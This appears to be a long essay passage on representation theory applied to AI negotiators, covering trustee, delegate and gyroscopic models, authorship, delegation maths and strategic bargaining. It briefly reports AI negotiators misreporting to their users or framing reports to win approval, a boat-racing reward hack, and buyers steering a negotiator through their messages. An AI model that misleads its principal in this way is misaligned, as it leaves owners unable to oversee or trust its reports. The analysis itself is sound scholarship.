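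Her second argument against heavy monitoring concerns motivation. In an experiment that Edward Deci published in 1971, people solved three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions. Nobody received any pay in the first session. In the second, one group received money for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter left the room, and the people who had received money solved fewer puzzles than the others. The usual explanation is that the payment had weakened their own interest in the puzzles. Mansbridge infers that public servants who already want to do good work will do it less well if voters or superiors control them tightly. Deci's experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since a legislator's fear of losing office is very different from a small payment for a puzzle. She also cites a later meta-analysis by Deci and others on rewards and motivation, which makes the general effect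 more credible but is still only indirect evidence about legislators.

Some monitoring is still necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge pictures a system with selection at its core and sanctions at its periphery. She borrows a distinction between police patrols, in which overseers continually look for wrongdoing, and fire alarms, in which they wait for someone affected to complain. Fire alarms require fewer resources when most agents are honest and competent.

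Agents also have to account for what they did. In what Mansbridge calls narrative accountability, the agent explains its reasons to the principal. In deliberative accountability, both ask and answer questions and find out whether they still agree. Her model needs accountability because good motives don't prevent mistakes. A public-spirited official who has lost touch with actual conditions will get things wrong, and people who leave everything to capable officials may lose the habit of thinking about public questions for themselves.

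Mansbridge argues that many negotiations go better behind closed doors, because negotiators need to show the other side that they understand its position, and they will be reluctant to do so if their own constituents may hold it against them. She would rather they publish their reasons than open the talks. Her example is the United States Supreme Court, whose justices deliberate in secret but publish the facts and reasons behind their decisions. The American commissioners in Paris did poorly by this standard, since they cut Jay's reasons out of their letter to Livingston.

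### Rehfeld's eight types

Andrew Rehfeld criticised Mansbridge's account in *Representation Rethought* (2009), as part of a wider attack on the habit of sorting representatives into trustees and delegates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks this habit runs together three separate questions:

- Does the representative aim at the good of all or the good of a part?
- Does she rely on her own judgement or on someone else's?
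- How far does she respond to sanctions, such as the prospect of losing an election?

If each of the three questions has two possible answers, there are eight types of representative. For example (not one of Rehfeld's), suppose the towns in a valley are negotiating over how to share a river, and each town council sends an envoy.

| Good aimed at | Judgement used | Response to sanctions | What the envoy does |
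|---|---|---|---|
| All | Her own | Weak | Seeks the division she thinks best for the valley, whatever it does to her career |
| All | Her own | Strong | Seeks the division she thinks best for the valley, but gives way if the council might dismiss her |
| All | Another's | Weak | Seeks what the council thinks best for the valley, because she believes she should defer to it |
| All | Another's | Strong | Seeks what the council thinks best for the valley, in order to keep her post |
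| A part | Her own | Weak | Seeks what she thinks best for her town, even if the council will be angry |
| A part | Her own | Strong | Seeks what she thinks best for her town, but avoids terms the council would punish |
| A part | Another's | Weak | Seeks what the council thinks best for the town, because she believes she should defer to it |
| A part | Another's | Strong | Seeks what the council thinks best for the town, in order to keep her post |

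The top row describes the traditional trustee and the bottom row the traditional delegate. They differ on all three questions, so their supporters can easily shift from one question to another without anybody noticing. Burke wanted members of Parliament to seek the nation's good and to use their own judgement, but a person can accept either idea without the other. The American commissioners in Paris used their own judgement against their instructions, but for one side's benefit, so neither "trustee" nor "delegate" describes them well.

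Rehfeld adds that the answers to the three questions don't determine who has the authority to decide. He uses this to explain two types that sound contradictory, the instructed trustee and the independent delegate. In the river talks, a council might order its envoy to work out for herself what would be best for the whole valley, which would make her a trustee because of her instructions. Another council might give its envoy full power to sign whatever she liked. If she still chose to telephone every evening and do what the council thought best, she would be acting as a delegate, though nobody had the right to make her do so.

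This last point shows that the word "mandate" is ambiguous. A mandate can fix the terms of a deal, or it can fix how the representative should decide, and the second kind may leave her much freedom. Rehfeld also argues that his three questions apply to anyone who makes decisions, and that political theorists are wrong to treat the trustee-delegate problem as special to democratic representation.

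The eight types are ideal types, and real cases won't fit them as neatly. Representatives respond to sanctions to different degrees, and an envoy could rely on her own judgement about water levels but on the council's about farming. The scheme is useful mainly for identifying what two people disagree about when one of them calls for a freer representative.

### Mansbridge's reply

Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, proposes replacing the trustee with the selection model. Representatives in this model are gyroscopic, which she now defines as relatively self-reliant in judgement and relatively unresponsive to sanctions. She takes both criteria from Rehfeld's three distinctions, so she has accepted a good part of his analysis. As in her earlier work, the definition leaves aims open. In the river example, it covers both an envoy who does her best for the valley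 and one who does her best for her town, provided that each follows her own judgement and is little swayed by the council's sanctions.

Mansbridge disagrees with Rehfeld mainly about what to study. She thinks his analysis concentrates on the characteristics of individual representatives, and she wants theorists to also study the relationship between representative and constituent, and the wider system, which includes unelected representatives and people outside the legislature. She also considers how people's view of the facts interacts with their view of what a representative ought to represent. Rehfeld replied in the same issue of the journal.

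Mansbridge's point about relationships is a good one for the selection model. Suppose one council chose an envoy because it had studied her record and wanted someone who thought as she did, while another chose its envoy at random. Both envoys could fall in the same row of the table, using their own judgement and ignoring threats, but only the first council would have exercised any real control through its choice. Rehfeld's questions help a principal say what kind of representative she wants, but she has to look at the process of selection and removal to find out whether she has a reliable way to get one and to get rid of one.

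### Applying the models to AI negotiators

Mansbridge developed these models for elected representatives and civil servants, and applying them to AI negotiators goes beyond her claims. There is some basis for doing so, because Mansbridge calls the selection model "context-free", though she is extending it only from American to European politics. Rehfeld also thinks his three questions apply to any decision-maker.

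An AI negotiator with instructions fixed beforehand comes closest to promissory representation. The owner writes "nothing under $170, and cash only" into the prompt and compares the deal with it afterward. This can be easier than checking a politician's promises, because a program can often make the comparison, as the merchant's software does in AP2's payment standard. But a politician makes her own promise, and keeps it partly because she could lose her seat if she breaks it. The AI negotiator has made no promise, and if it follows the prompt, that is because training has made it likely to follow instructions. The promises come from the provider, which may publish an account of how its models behave.

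Expected approval can shape an AI negotiator in two ways. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer raters liked. Those raters knew nothing about this bicycle or its owner. The owner's approval can also matter during the sale, if she has to consent before the deal binds. A negotiator that proposes terms because it predicts she will accept them behaves much like an anticipatory legislator, except that it does not face re-election. Its conduct in this sale affects the model later only if the provider uses the record in further training.

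Mansbridge's standard for anticipatory representation transfers well, because the owner may know about the talks only from the negotiator's report. Suppose the negotiator settles at $172 and truthfully tells her that this is above her floor. She will probably approve. But if the report omits that the buyer had offered $190 for delivery by Friday, she has approved the deal without learning what she most needed to know. A provider that counted how often users approve deals would score this as a success. A better test is whether the owner comes away knowing more about what buyers will pay, and the negotiator knowing more about what she wants.

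Choosing a model for its known dispositions, such as honesty, patience or readiness to walk away, resembles gyroscopic representation. Unlike a voter, the owner can run her candidate through many practice sales before she relies on it, or more likely read the results of someone who has. The selection model of representation depends on knowing the candidate, and repeated tests are a good source of that knowledge as long as the real sale resembles them.

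But voters usually choose a gyroscopic legislator for the side she is on, and a general-purpose AI model has no side until someone assigns it one. The same model can sell for the owner and later buy for somebody else, and it could even act for both parties to one sale. A purely gyroscopic AI negotiator, with no instructions at all, would therefore have nobody to represent. The owner can select a model for how it bargains and how carefully it treats a principal's interests, but she has to tell it that she is the principal and roughly what she wants. In Rehfeld's terms, its aim comes from an instruction even when it uses its own judgement about everything else.

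A constituent's letter is unlikely to replace convictions that a legislator has formed over a lifetime, but a few sentences in a prompt can change how an AI model acts on the dispositions it acquired in training. This lets the owner correct a model that is too soft for her taste, but it also makes a good record under one prompt weaker evidence of what the model will do under another. The model reads the buyer's messages too, so if the owner can make it more generous by writing to it, a clever buyer may be able to do the same. The model would then lack the steadiness that makes a gyroscopic representative worth choosing.

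An AI negotiator seeks no re-election, so in Rehfeld's scheme it counts as less responsive to sanctions, whatever its principal does. It should also aim at the good of one party. That leaves the principal only two of his eight types of representative to choose between. The negotiator can use its own judgement for her benefit or defer to hers, and she can choose differently for each term of the deal.

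The same fact weakens one of Mansbridge's arguments for leaving representatives alone. Deci's subjects were people who enjoyed puzzles, and his result is no reason to think that watching an AI negotiator would reduce its motivation. Keeping a written record of the talks also takes a program almost no time, while officials lose working time to their paperwork. Mansbridge's argument from unpredictable decisions is unaffected, since having a machine negotiate does not help the owner foresee the trailer.

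The second part of the gyroscopic standard, ease of removal, depends partly on the provider. The owner can stop using a negotiator at any time, without waiting for an election. But the provider can put a new model behind the same product, and what she knows about the old one may not apply to the new one. It can also withdraw a model that has served her well, which has the same effect as a term limit. Removal protects only principals who have more deals to come. A company that buys paper every month can drop a negotiator that overpaid and do better next month. Someone selling a single bicycle gains nothing from removing the negotiator after a bad sale, so she depends on having chosen it well or on keeping the right to refuse the deal.

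## Authorship of an agreement under each model

How far a principal is the author of an agreement depends on three questions about each of its terms:

- Did she decide its content?
- Could she have made it otherwise?
- Can she give the reasons for it?

She decides the content of a term when she picks it over some alternative she has in mind. Signing a list that includes it isn't enough. She could have made the term otherwise if, had she preferred a different one that the other side would also have accepted, the agreement would contain that one instead. The other side's acceptance is part of this test because neither party can dictate terms to the other. She can give the reasons for a term when she can explain why it suits her and what would have to change before it stopped suiting her.

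The answers can differ. If the owner of the bicycle tosses a coin to pick a collection day and tells her negotiator to arrange Tuesday, she decided the day and could have picked another, but she has no reason for her choice. If the negotiator asks whether she would prefer Wednesday and she doesn't bother to reply, she could have changed the day but left the decision to the negotiator. If she reads the negotiator's reasons for accepting the trailer after the sale is over, and agrees with them, she can give good reasons for a term that she neither chose nor could have changed.

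### Hobbes on authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes thought that a person becomes the author of an agreement simply by authorising someone to make it. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he traces the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. A representative is an actor who speaks or acts in someone else's name. The author owns the actor's words and deeds, much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do an act, and the actor gets it by commission from the person who holds that right. An actor who makes a covenant by authority binds the author "no lesse than if he had made it himselfe".

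If a principal tells her negotiator to buy flour on any terms, she gives it what Hobbes calls authority "without stint", and she is the author of every term it agrees to. If she limits the commission, she owns only what falls within it. Hobbes says an author also owns the wrongs she orders. If an actor has covenanted to obey and the author orders him to break the law of nature, only the author has broken it.

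The limits on an actor's authority create a risk for the other side. Hobbes says that anyone who makes a covenant with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so at his own peril. The other party may ask to see the authority, and is normally free of the covenant if the actor doesn't show it. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the covenant binds the actor alone.

These rules fit AI negotiators badly. A supplier who insists on seeing the whole commission will also see the buyer's top price, and software that exceeds its commission has no money to keep the bargain. The supplier might want what Hobbes calls a surety, an author who promises to perform if someone else doesn't. The provider of the AI negotiator could be the surety.

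Hobbes's account explains who must honour an agreement, but it doesn't show that the author had any say in it. Pettit (2010) points out in *Varieties of public representation* that Hobbes was willing to call even a hereditary, absolute monarch the representative of his people. Such a king's subjects didn't choose his policies, can't change them and may not know the reasons for them. Pitkin classed authorisation as a formal view of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view has no standard for how well a representative behaves, only a test of whether he holds his position legitimately. Similarly, a supplier can learn from a signed authorisation whom to bill, but not whether the buyer would recognise the contract as hers.

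Hobbes asks for more in the case of guardians, who may act for children and for people who have lost the use of reason. Those people cannot be authors of a guardian's acts unless they later gain or recover their reason and judge the acts reasonable. Hobbes doesn't apply this condition to competent adults, but it implies that owning an act requires the ability to judge it, which is close to the question about reasons.

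### Pettit on steering and indicating

Pettit, a philosopher, assumes that representative government is meant to give people control over government, so he needs a narrower idea of representation than Hobbes's. He distinguishes two ways in which a representative's choices can match what the represented want. In responsive representation, he chooses as he does because they want it, and would choose differently if they wanted something else. In indicative representation, he is similar enough to them that his choices show what they would choose. A citizens' assembly picked by lot is an example of the second kind. Nobody tells its members what to conclude, but if they are a fair sample, their conclusion is evidence of what the public would think after studying the issue as they did.

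An observer who knows what the principal wants can predict what a responsive representative will do. With an indicative representative, the observer can instead infer what the principal would want from what the representative does. Both representatives may sign the same contract, and the difference appears only when the principal changes her mind. The responsive representative then adjusts what it does, while the indicative one carries on as before and no longer indicates anything about her. A principal with an indicative representative may therefore get the terms she would have chosen without being able to change any of them.

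### The flour contract

Suppose a baker needs 20,000 kg of flour for the coming year. She wants a contract with no right to cancel, and she sets a limit of $0.90 per kg. The supplier will deliver equal amounts each month, and she will pay on delivery. Flour she can't use is worthless to her. Her lease comes up for renewal at mid-year, and she thinks she has a 10% chance of losing the shop and closing. She mentioned this in the background notes she gave her AI negotiator, but she never connected it with the flour.

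The supplier is willing to sell on her terms at $0.90. He also offers a price of $0.93 per kg with a right to cancel at mid-year, an option she hadn't thought of.

The firm contract costs 20,000 × 0.90 = $18,000 whether she closes or not. The other contract costs $18,600 if she stays open and half of that, $9,300, if she closes. Its expected cost is

0.9 × 18,600 + 0.1 × 9,300 = 16,740 + 930 = $17,670

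which is $330 less than the firm contract. If *p* is the chance of closing, the expected cost is 18,600 − 9,300*p*, so the right to cancel is worth its price whenever *p* is above about 6.5%.

Under the promissory model, the baker's terms are binding orders. Under the anticipatory and gyroscopic models, the negotiator treats them only as information about what she had in mind, and it has authority to agree to something else.

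| Model | Contract | Expected cost | Did she decide the terms? | Could she have made them otherwise? | Can she give the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promissory | $0.90, firm | $18,000 | Yes | Yes, but only before the talks | Yes for her limits, no for refusing the offer |
| Anticipatory | Whichever it expects her to approve | $18,000 or $17,670 | No, she approves them | She can refuse, but can pick the other contract only if she hears of it | Only as far as the report explains them |
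| Gyroscopic | $0.93, with a right to cancel | $17,670 | No | Only by appointing a different negotiator | Yes for the appointment, and for the terms if it explains them |

The promissory negotiator refuses the $0.93 offer and signs at $0.90. The baker set the limits of this contract and can defend them, but its expected cost is $330 higher because it lacks a right to cancel, a term she never considered. If her business partner asks why she turned down that right, she can only answer that she had ruled out paying more than $0.90. She would have had the choice if she had also told the negotiator to report any offer outside her limits that looked cheaper overall. She would then have to be reachable during the talks and trust the negotiator to recognise which offers to report.

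The anticipatory negotiator has to predict what the baker will approve, and it also writes the report that she will read. Suppose she must consent before the contract binds. If the negotiator expects her to look mainly at the price per kilo, it can sign the firm contract and write, "I got the flour at your limit of $0.90." If it expects her to follow an argument about the lease, it can take the other offer and write, "This costs $330 less on average, and you won't have to pay for flour you can't use." Both reports are true, and she would probably approve either, so her approval does little to show which contract she would have preferred if she had seen both. Mansbridge, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, makes a related criticism of elections, that a yes-or-no signal conveys much less than speech does.

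As in politics, the drawback of this model is that the representative has a reason to shape the approval it seeks. It can do this without lying, but experiments have found AI negotiators misreporting to their own users.

The timing of the review also matters. Suppose the baker doesn't approve the contract beforehand but decides at the end of the year whether to keep the negotiator. There is a 90% chance that the shop will still be open, and then she will see that she paid $600 extra for a right she never used. If she judges by results, a negotiator that forecasts her reaction will choose the firm contract, although it costs more on average. She can remove this incentive by judging the decision on what the negotiator knew at the time, but that takes more work than looking at the bill.

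The gyroscopic negotiator behaves differently because the baker chose it for its habits. Suppose it has a record of considering total cost and paying modest sums to avoid commitments that are hard to escape. It reads about the lease, does the calculation and accepts the $0.93. The baker gets the cheaper contract without having to foresee the offer or answer a message, but she is the author of little beyond the appointment. A negotiator with a stronger preference for low prices would have signed the firm contract, and she would have had just as little to do with that decision.

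In Pettit's terms, this negotiator indicates what the baker would choose only while its information about her is accurate. Suppose her landlord called yesterday and all but promised to renew the lease, so the chance of closing is now 2%. The expected cost of the contract with the right to cancel is now $18,414, which is $414 more than the firm one, but the negotiator is still acting on her old notes. The promissory negotiator would have avoided this mistake, though only by luck, because it ignored the lease.

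Expected cost may not be the right measure for her. If she lost her shop, the firm contract would leave her owing $9,000 for flour she couldn't use, and she might pay far more than $330 to avoid that. Or she may be so short of cash that an extra $600 over the year is a serious problem. The negotiator can do the arithmetic, but it is up to her to say how she feels about these risks, and under the gyroscopic model nobody has to ask her.

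### Choosing a negotiator as a form of authorship

A defender of the gyroscopic model would say this undervalues the appointment. Mansbridge insists that the voter "remains in charge" in gyroscopic representation, because the voter decides what kind of person to put into the political system. The argument is stronger for the baker than for a voter. A voter casts one of thousands of votes for one of hundreds of legislators, so she has very little influence over any particular law. The baker alone chooses the only negotiator on her side, and that choice may decide which contract she gets.

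But a person can make a difference to a result without being its author. Someone who commissions a portrait determines that it will exist and roughly what its style will be, but the painter is still its author. How much the patron contributed depends on what they knew and asked for, and the same is true of the baker. If she chose the negotiator because a friend liked it, she has decided almost nothing about the flour. If she ran fifty practice purchases, saw that the negotiator would regularly pay 3% or 4% more for a right to cancel, and chose it for that reason, she has decided on a policy, and the $0.93 contract is an application of it. She can explain the policy, and she could have had a different one by choosing a different system.

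So selection can be a form of authorship, but only as far as the principal can predict what she is choosing. But Mansbridge recommends selection especially for agents who face decisions that nobody can predict, so it is most useful where the principal can claim least authorship of the individual terms. She can still claim that she chose the kind of judgement that produced them. That may be enough for a routine supply contract, but it seems insufficient for something she will have to live with, such as the lease itself.

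An explanation afterwards, which Mansbridge's selection model already requires, can supply some of what is missing. If the negotiator explains the calculation, the baker can question it and, if persuaded, defend the contract as well as if she had thought of it herself. She still didn't decide the terms and couldn't have changed them. But the conversation can improve what she asks for next year, and it lets her mention the landlord's call.

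### Instructions that are the principal's in name only

A person can write or approve a term without having decided on it. This is a problem for the promissory model, which seems strongest on authorship because the baker wrote the instructions. She may have copied "no right to cancel" from last year's order, or left a box ticked on the provider's form, in which case the form's designer had more to do with the term than she did. She may also have misunderstood the term, perhaps thinking that it stopped only the supplier from cancelling. A negotiator that follows her words exactly will then get her a contract that she didn't want and can't explain.

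Schrage takes this doubt further in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management. He argues that principal-agent theory wrongly assumes that the principal is a single decision-maker. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he treats a person as several selves with different preferences at different times. A perfectly faithful agent can still serve the wrong self, because it follows whichever one is writing the prompt. He also regards every default setting as a decision the designer has made on the user's behalf.

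His main example is a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, mostly by pressing "approve". In another, the same officer has told an agent that manages supply contracts to flag any renewal that costs over 5% more. At 11pm, the officer orders it to let one through anyway. Both the rule and the override come from the principal, so knowing who gave the order doesn't settle which one the agent should follow.

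Schrage would give more authority to instructions that people write after reflection and away from temptation. That is sensible when the late order comes from tiredness, but the late order may also be better informed, for example if the officer learned at 10.30pm that the supplier is about to raise its prices again. Burke's objection to deciding before the discussion applies to a person's own earlier rules as much as to anyone else's. Schrage allows for this by having the agent record the conflict and raise it with the principal instead of silently obeying either order.

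Schrage also proposes Reflective Escrow for the cases that matter most. The agent finishes the task but withholds the result until the principal revises the prompt. The revision has to change an assumption, a criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off, and rewording doesn't count. This would make it harder to approve a deal without thinking. But a principal who understands a deal and is content with it may have nothing to revise, and would have to invent a change to get the result released. The paper reports no trial of Reflective Escrow. Schrage also suggests measuring how often people accept an AI's recommendations, but concedes that the rate is hard to interpret. Someone who changes one recommendation in seventeen is deferring about 94% of the time, which could mean either justified trust or inattention.

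Vague instructions have a different problem, which is that they decide very little. If the baker writes only "get me a good deal on flour", she understands every word and copied none of it, but she leaves almost all the terms undecided. Experiments suggest that people who delegate with vague goals also feel less responsible for what follows. Detailed instructions give her more authorship only if she has thought about the details. Before the talks, the negotiator could ask, "You've said no right to cancel, but your lease may end in June. Do you want to be able to stop deliveries then?" Whichever answer she gave, she would have decided that term herself, for a reason, knowing that she could have decided it differently.

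## What formal models say about instructing and selecting a negotiator

A question before the talks can fill one gap in a mandate, such as whether the baker wants a right to cancel, but no principal can fill every gap this way. In economics, a *complete contingent contract* fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can hardly ever write one. In its example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

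Contracts have gaps for several reasons. People don't think of everything, and thinking and drafting take effort. A court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify. The parties may prefer to settle a point later, when they expect to know more. Someone may keep quiet about a contingency because mentioning it would reveal information. For example, if the baker asks her supplier for a right to cancel, he learns that she might close.

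Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these gaps with mistakes in reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mistakes as routine and largely unavoidable, so they think designers should look for the best incomplete specification, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. A principal who writes a prompt is in much the same position.

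With human agents, law and custom fill many of the gaps. Someone whose contract mentions only carrying boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes will knock it over. A language model may well infer the unwritten rule from its training text. But custom supplies only the terms most people would want, so it doesn't settle whether this baker would pay three cents a kilo for a right to cancel.

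More instructions can even make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Price is usually the easiest term of a deal to measure. An instruction about price alone can make the principal lose more on the other terms than it saves on price, as the baker's limit of $0.90 did.

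When a mandate doesn't cover an issue, someone still has to decide it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if the managers still approve every decision. A right of consent may therefore give a principal less control than she thinks, so it matters how much discretion she allows in the first place.

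### How much discretion to allow

Suppose the owner of the bicycle lists it at $250 and would take as little as $150. The best discount, θ, depends on the buyer, and only the negotiator will find out what it is. It ranges from 0 (no discount) to 1 ($100 off), with every value equally likely. If the negotiator gives a discount of *a*, the owner's loss is (a − θ)². Too small a discount may drive the buyer away, and too large a discount gives away money. The negotiator is a little too generous and wants to give a discount of θ + b. If b is 0.3, it wants to give $30 too much.

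The owner could order a fixed discount. The best one is the middle of the range, $50, and her expected loss is then the variance of θ:

∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If she gives the negotiator full discretion, the discount is always wrong by b, so she loses b². Full discretion is better for her than the fixed order if b is less than √(1/12), or about 0.29.

She could also allow discretion up to a cap of 1 − b. The negotiator then gives the discount it wants, θ + b, until it reaches the cap, which happens when θ is 1 − 2b. For higher values of θ it gives the cap. Her expected loss is

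(1 − 2b)b² + ∫ (1 − b − θ)² dθ, with θ from 1 − 2b to 1,

which comes to (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2. This cap is the best one because it is the midpoint of the cases to which it applies. When the negotiator reaches it, the owner knows only that θ is somewhere between 1 − 2b and 1, and 1 − b is the discount she would choose on that information.

Finally, she could keep the decision and ask the negotiator what it has learned. If she can't check the answer, the negotiator has a reason to exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel calculated how much such a report can convey when both sides know this. At a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the negotiator can credibly report only whether the best discount is low or high. At 0.25 or more, it can't credibly report anything, and the owner may as well fix the discount beforehand.

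| Bias b | Fixed discount | Owner decides after a report she can't check | Full discretion | Discretion up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The square root of a loss gives the size of a typical error. At b = 0.3, the typical error is about $29 for the fixed discount, $30 for full discretion and $23 for the cap. The cap at that bias is $70, so the lowest price is $180. The owner's original order, "nothing under $170", would be exactly right for a negotiator that is $20 too generous.

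Holmström set out this problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, restate the version with a uniform state and squared losses. They credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with proving that no other rule does better than the cap, and cite Wouter Dessein for the model of full discretion. In these models, the principal should give more discretion to a negotiator whose aims are closer to hers. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, also traces this result to Holmström.

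Uncertainty favours discretion too. If the best discount could be anywhere from $0 to $200, the fixed order would lose four times as much, while full discretion would lose the same as before. This puts a figure on Burke's argument about knowledge, since under these assumptions a free negotiator is better than a fixed order if its bias is less than about 29% of the range of possible best discounts. But a cap is better than either whenever the bias is between zero and half the range, so the case for leaving a negotiator entirely free is weak unless it shares the principal's aims almost exactly or limits are hard to write.

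The column on reports covers the case where a negotiator messages its owner and lets her decide. When the negotiator's bias is small, the owner loses more this way than by letting it decide, because she has to discount what it tells her. Dessein also found that a principal usually does worse by keeping a veto than by delegating outright, unless the principal's and agent's aims are very far apart. These results assume that the principal can't check the agent's reports. An owner who can read the full record of the talks is better placed, because she can check at least what the buyer put in writing.

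Anesi and Seidmann show that some of these conclusions change when there are only a few possible states. The principal should then often forbid compromises, as in their example of a judge who tells jurors not to convict on a lesser charge merely because they can't agree about a serious one. Anesi and Seidmann also show that when the negotiator's bias is moderate, a principal can do better with one who can't tell some of the states apart, so more expertise isn't always an advantage.

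*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who has no idea how likely each state is and wants to limit her loss in the worst one. A fixed cap no longer helps her, because the negotiator's full bias may still take effect in some state. If she has to choose a single rule, she can do no better than full discretion when b is up to 1/2, or a fixed action when b is higher. She can do better by choosing the limits at random. Suppose b is 1/2, so the negotiator wants to give $50 too much. If the owner orders a discount of $25 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the negotiator choose any discount from $50 to $100, her worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

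Under the best random rule, at the same bias, the negotiator is always allowed to give a default discount of about $41 but never one between $41 and $59. Sometimes it may also choose from a range above this gap, whose ends vary at random. The gap discourages the negotiator from exceeding the default just to give a slightly larger discount. A program could easily carry out such a lottery, and the random limits would also make it harder for a repeat customer to work out the owner's floor. But if someone asks the owner why one buyer got a better price than another, she will have to say that it was partly chance.

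### Choosing a negotiator with different values

In the discretion models, the ideal negotiator has no bias. In bargaining, a biased negotiator can be better, because the other side responds to the kind of negotiator it faces.

Suppose a buyer values a good at $100 and the seller values it at $40. If they split the difference, the price is (40 + 100)/2 = $70 and each gains $30. Now suppose the seller appoints a negotiator who acts as if the good were worth $60. Splitting the difference then gives a price of (60 + 100)/2 = $80. The seller still values the good at $40, so she gains $40 instead of $30 by choosing a negotiator who doesn't share her valuation.

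Economists call this strategic delegation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and reports that this literature commonly advises appointing someone less desperate for a deal than oneself. After Schelling, Stephen Jones and Björn Segendorff studied bargaining in which both sides appoint representatives.

The buyer can do the same. If his negotiator acts as if the good were worth only $80 to him, the price goes back to $70 and neither side has gained from its choice of negotiator. If the seller's negotiator insists on at least $75 and the buyer's will pay at most $65, there is no deal, and the two principals lose the $60 they could have shared. The table gives the seller's gain, then the buyer's, for each combination of faithful and hard negotiators.

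| | Buyer's negotiator acts on $100 | Buyer's negotiator acts on $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's negotiator acts on $40 | $30, $30 | $12.50, $47.50 |
| Seller's negotiator acts on $75 | $47.50, $12.50 | $0, $0 |

Each principal wants whichever type of negotiator, hard or faithful, the other does not have. If they have to choose without knowing the other's choice, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which each appoints a hard negotiator with probability 7/12. Both then appoint hard negotiators in about 34% of sales, and those sales fail. On average each principal gains about $19.80, roughly a third less than if both had appointed faithful negotiators.

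The gain also depends on the other side seeing the appointment and believing it. Suppose the seller secretly appoints the negotiator who insists on $75. The buyer still thinks she will take anything over $40, so he offers $70 and treats the refusal as a bluff. She then loses a sale that would have gained her $30. The appointment also fails if the buyer knows about it but can appeal to the seller directly, because she would take $70 rather than lose the sale. She benefits only if she gives up the controls that make her an author of the terms during the talks, including any right to send new instructions or to approve a deal that her negotiator has refused.

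A mandate can have the same effect. If the seller publicly orders her negotiator to take nothing under $80 and can't change the order, a buyer who believes this should pay $80. The strategic argument therefore supports commitment, whether through the principal's choice of negotiator or through her instructions. The argument still counts against the simplest version of Mansbridge's selection model, in which the principal looks for someone who already wants what she wants.

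Hadfield and Koh think AI could make strategic delegation more common. A principal hiring a human negotiator has to choose among the people available, but in theory she can give an AI negotiator any preferences. They suggest studying a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their negotiators' aims and the negotiators then bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. They also note that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, which would solve the problem of visibility. But an ordinary user of a commercial service has no obvious way to prove to a buyer what her prompt contains or that she won't change it before his next message.

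### Models of selection and sanction in politics

James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) models how well the threat of removal works when representatives differ in their aims. If politicians are all alike, voters can announce a standard and dismiss anyone who falls short. They lose nothing by carrying out the threat, since the replacement will be the same. But if politicians differ even slightly, voters on election day do best to choose whichever candidate seems to be the better type, regardless of any standard they announced. Trying to select good politicians therefore weakens the threat of removal.

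The same thing can happen to a company that buys paper every month. It may threaten to drop a negotiator that overpays, but if it still thinks this negotiator is the best available, it won't want to carry out the threat.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when the public should be able to remove an official. In their model, an official knows which of two policies is better, while the public has only an opinion. Some officials share the public's interests and others want the opposite. An official who strongly wants to stay in office will choose the popular policy even when they know it is worse.

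Suppose that public opinion is right 70% of the time and that 60% of officials share the public's interests. Officials who cannot be removed follow their own judgement and choose the right policy 60% of the time. Officials who want above all to keep their jobs follow public opinion, so they are right 70% of the time. But officials who share the public's interests then behave the same as those who don't, so the public can't learn which kind it has, and in a final term, with no election ahead, its official is right only 60% of the time. If instead 80% of officials share the public's interests, it is better to leave them free from the start. Maskin and Tirole argue for independence where the public knows little about the decision and would take a long time to learn how it turned out.

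*Delegates or Trustees?* by Justin Fox and Kenneth Shotts (2009) adds that voters may be unsure about a politician's competence as well as the politician's aims. If voters mainly want to know whether a politician shares their aims, the politician can reassure them by doing what they already favour, as a delegate would. If they mainly want to know whether the politician is competent, the politician benefits from acting on expert knowledge, as a trustee would. Politicians with the same convictions can therefore behave like delegates or trustees depending on what voters want to learn.

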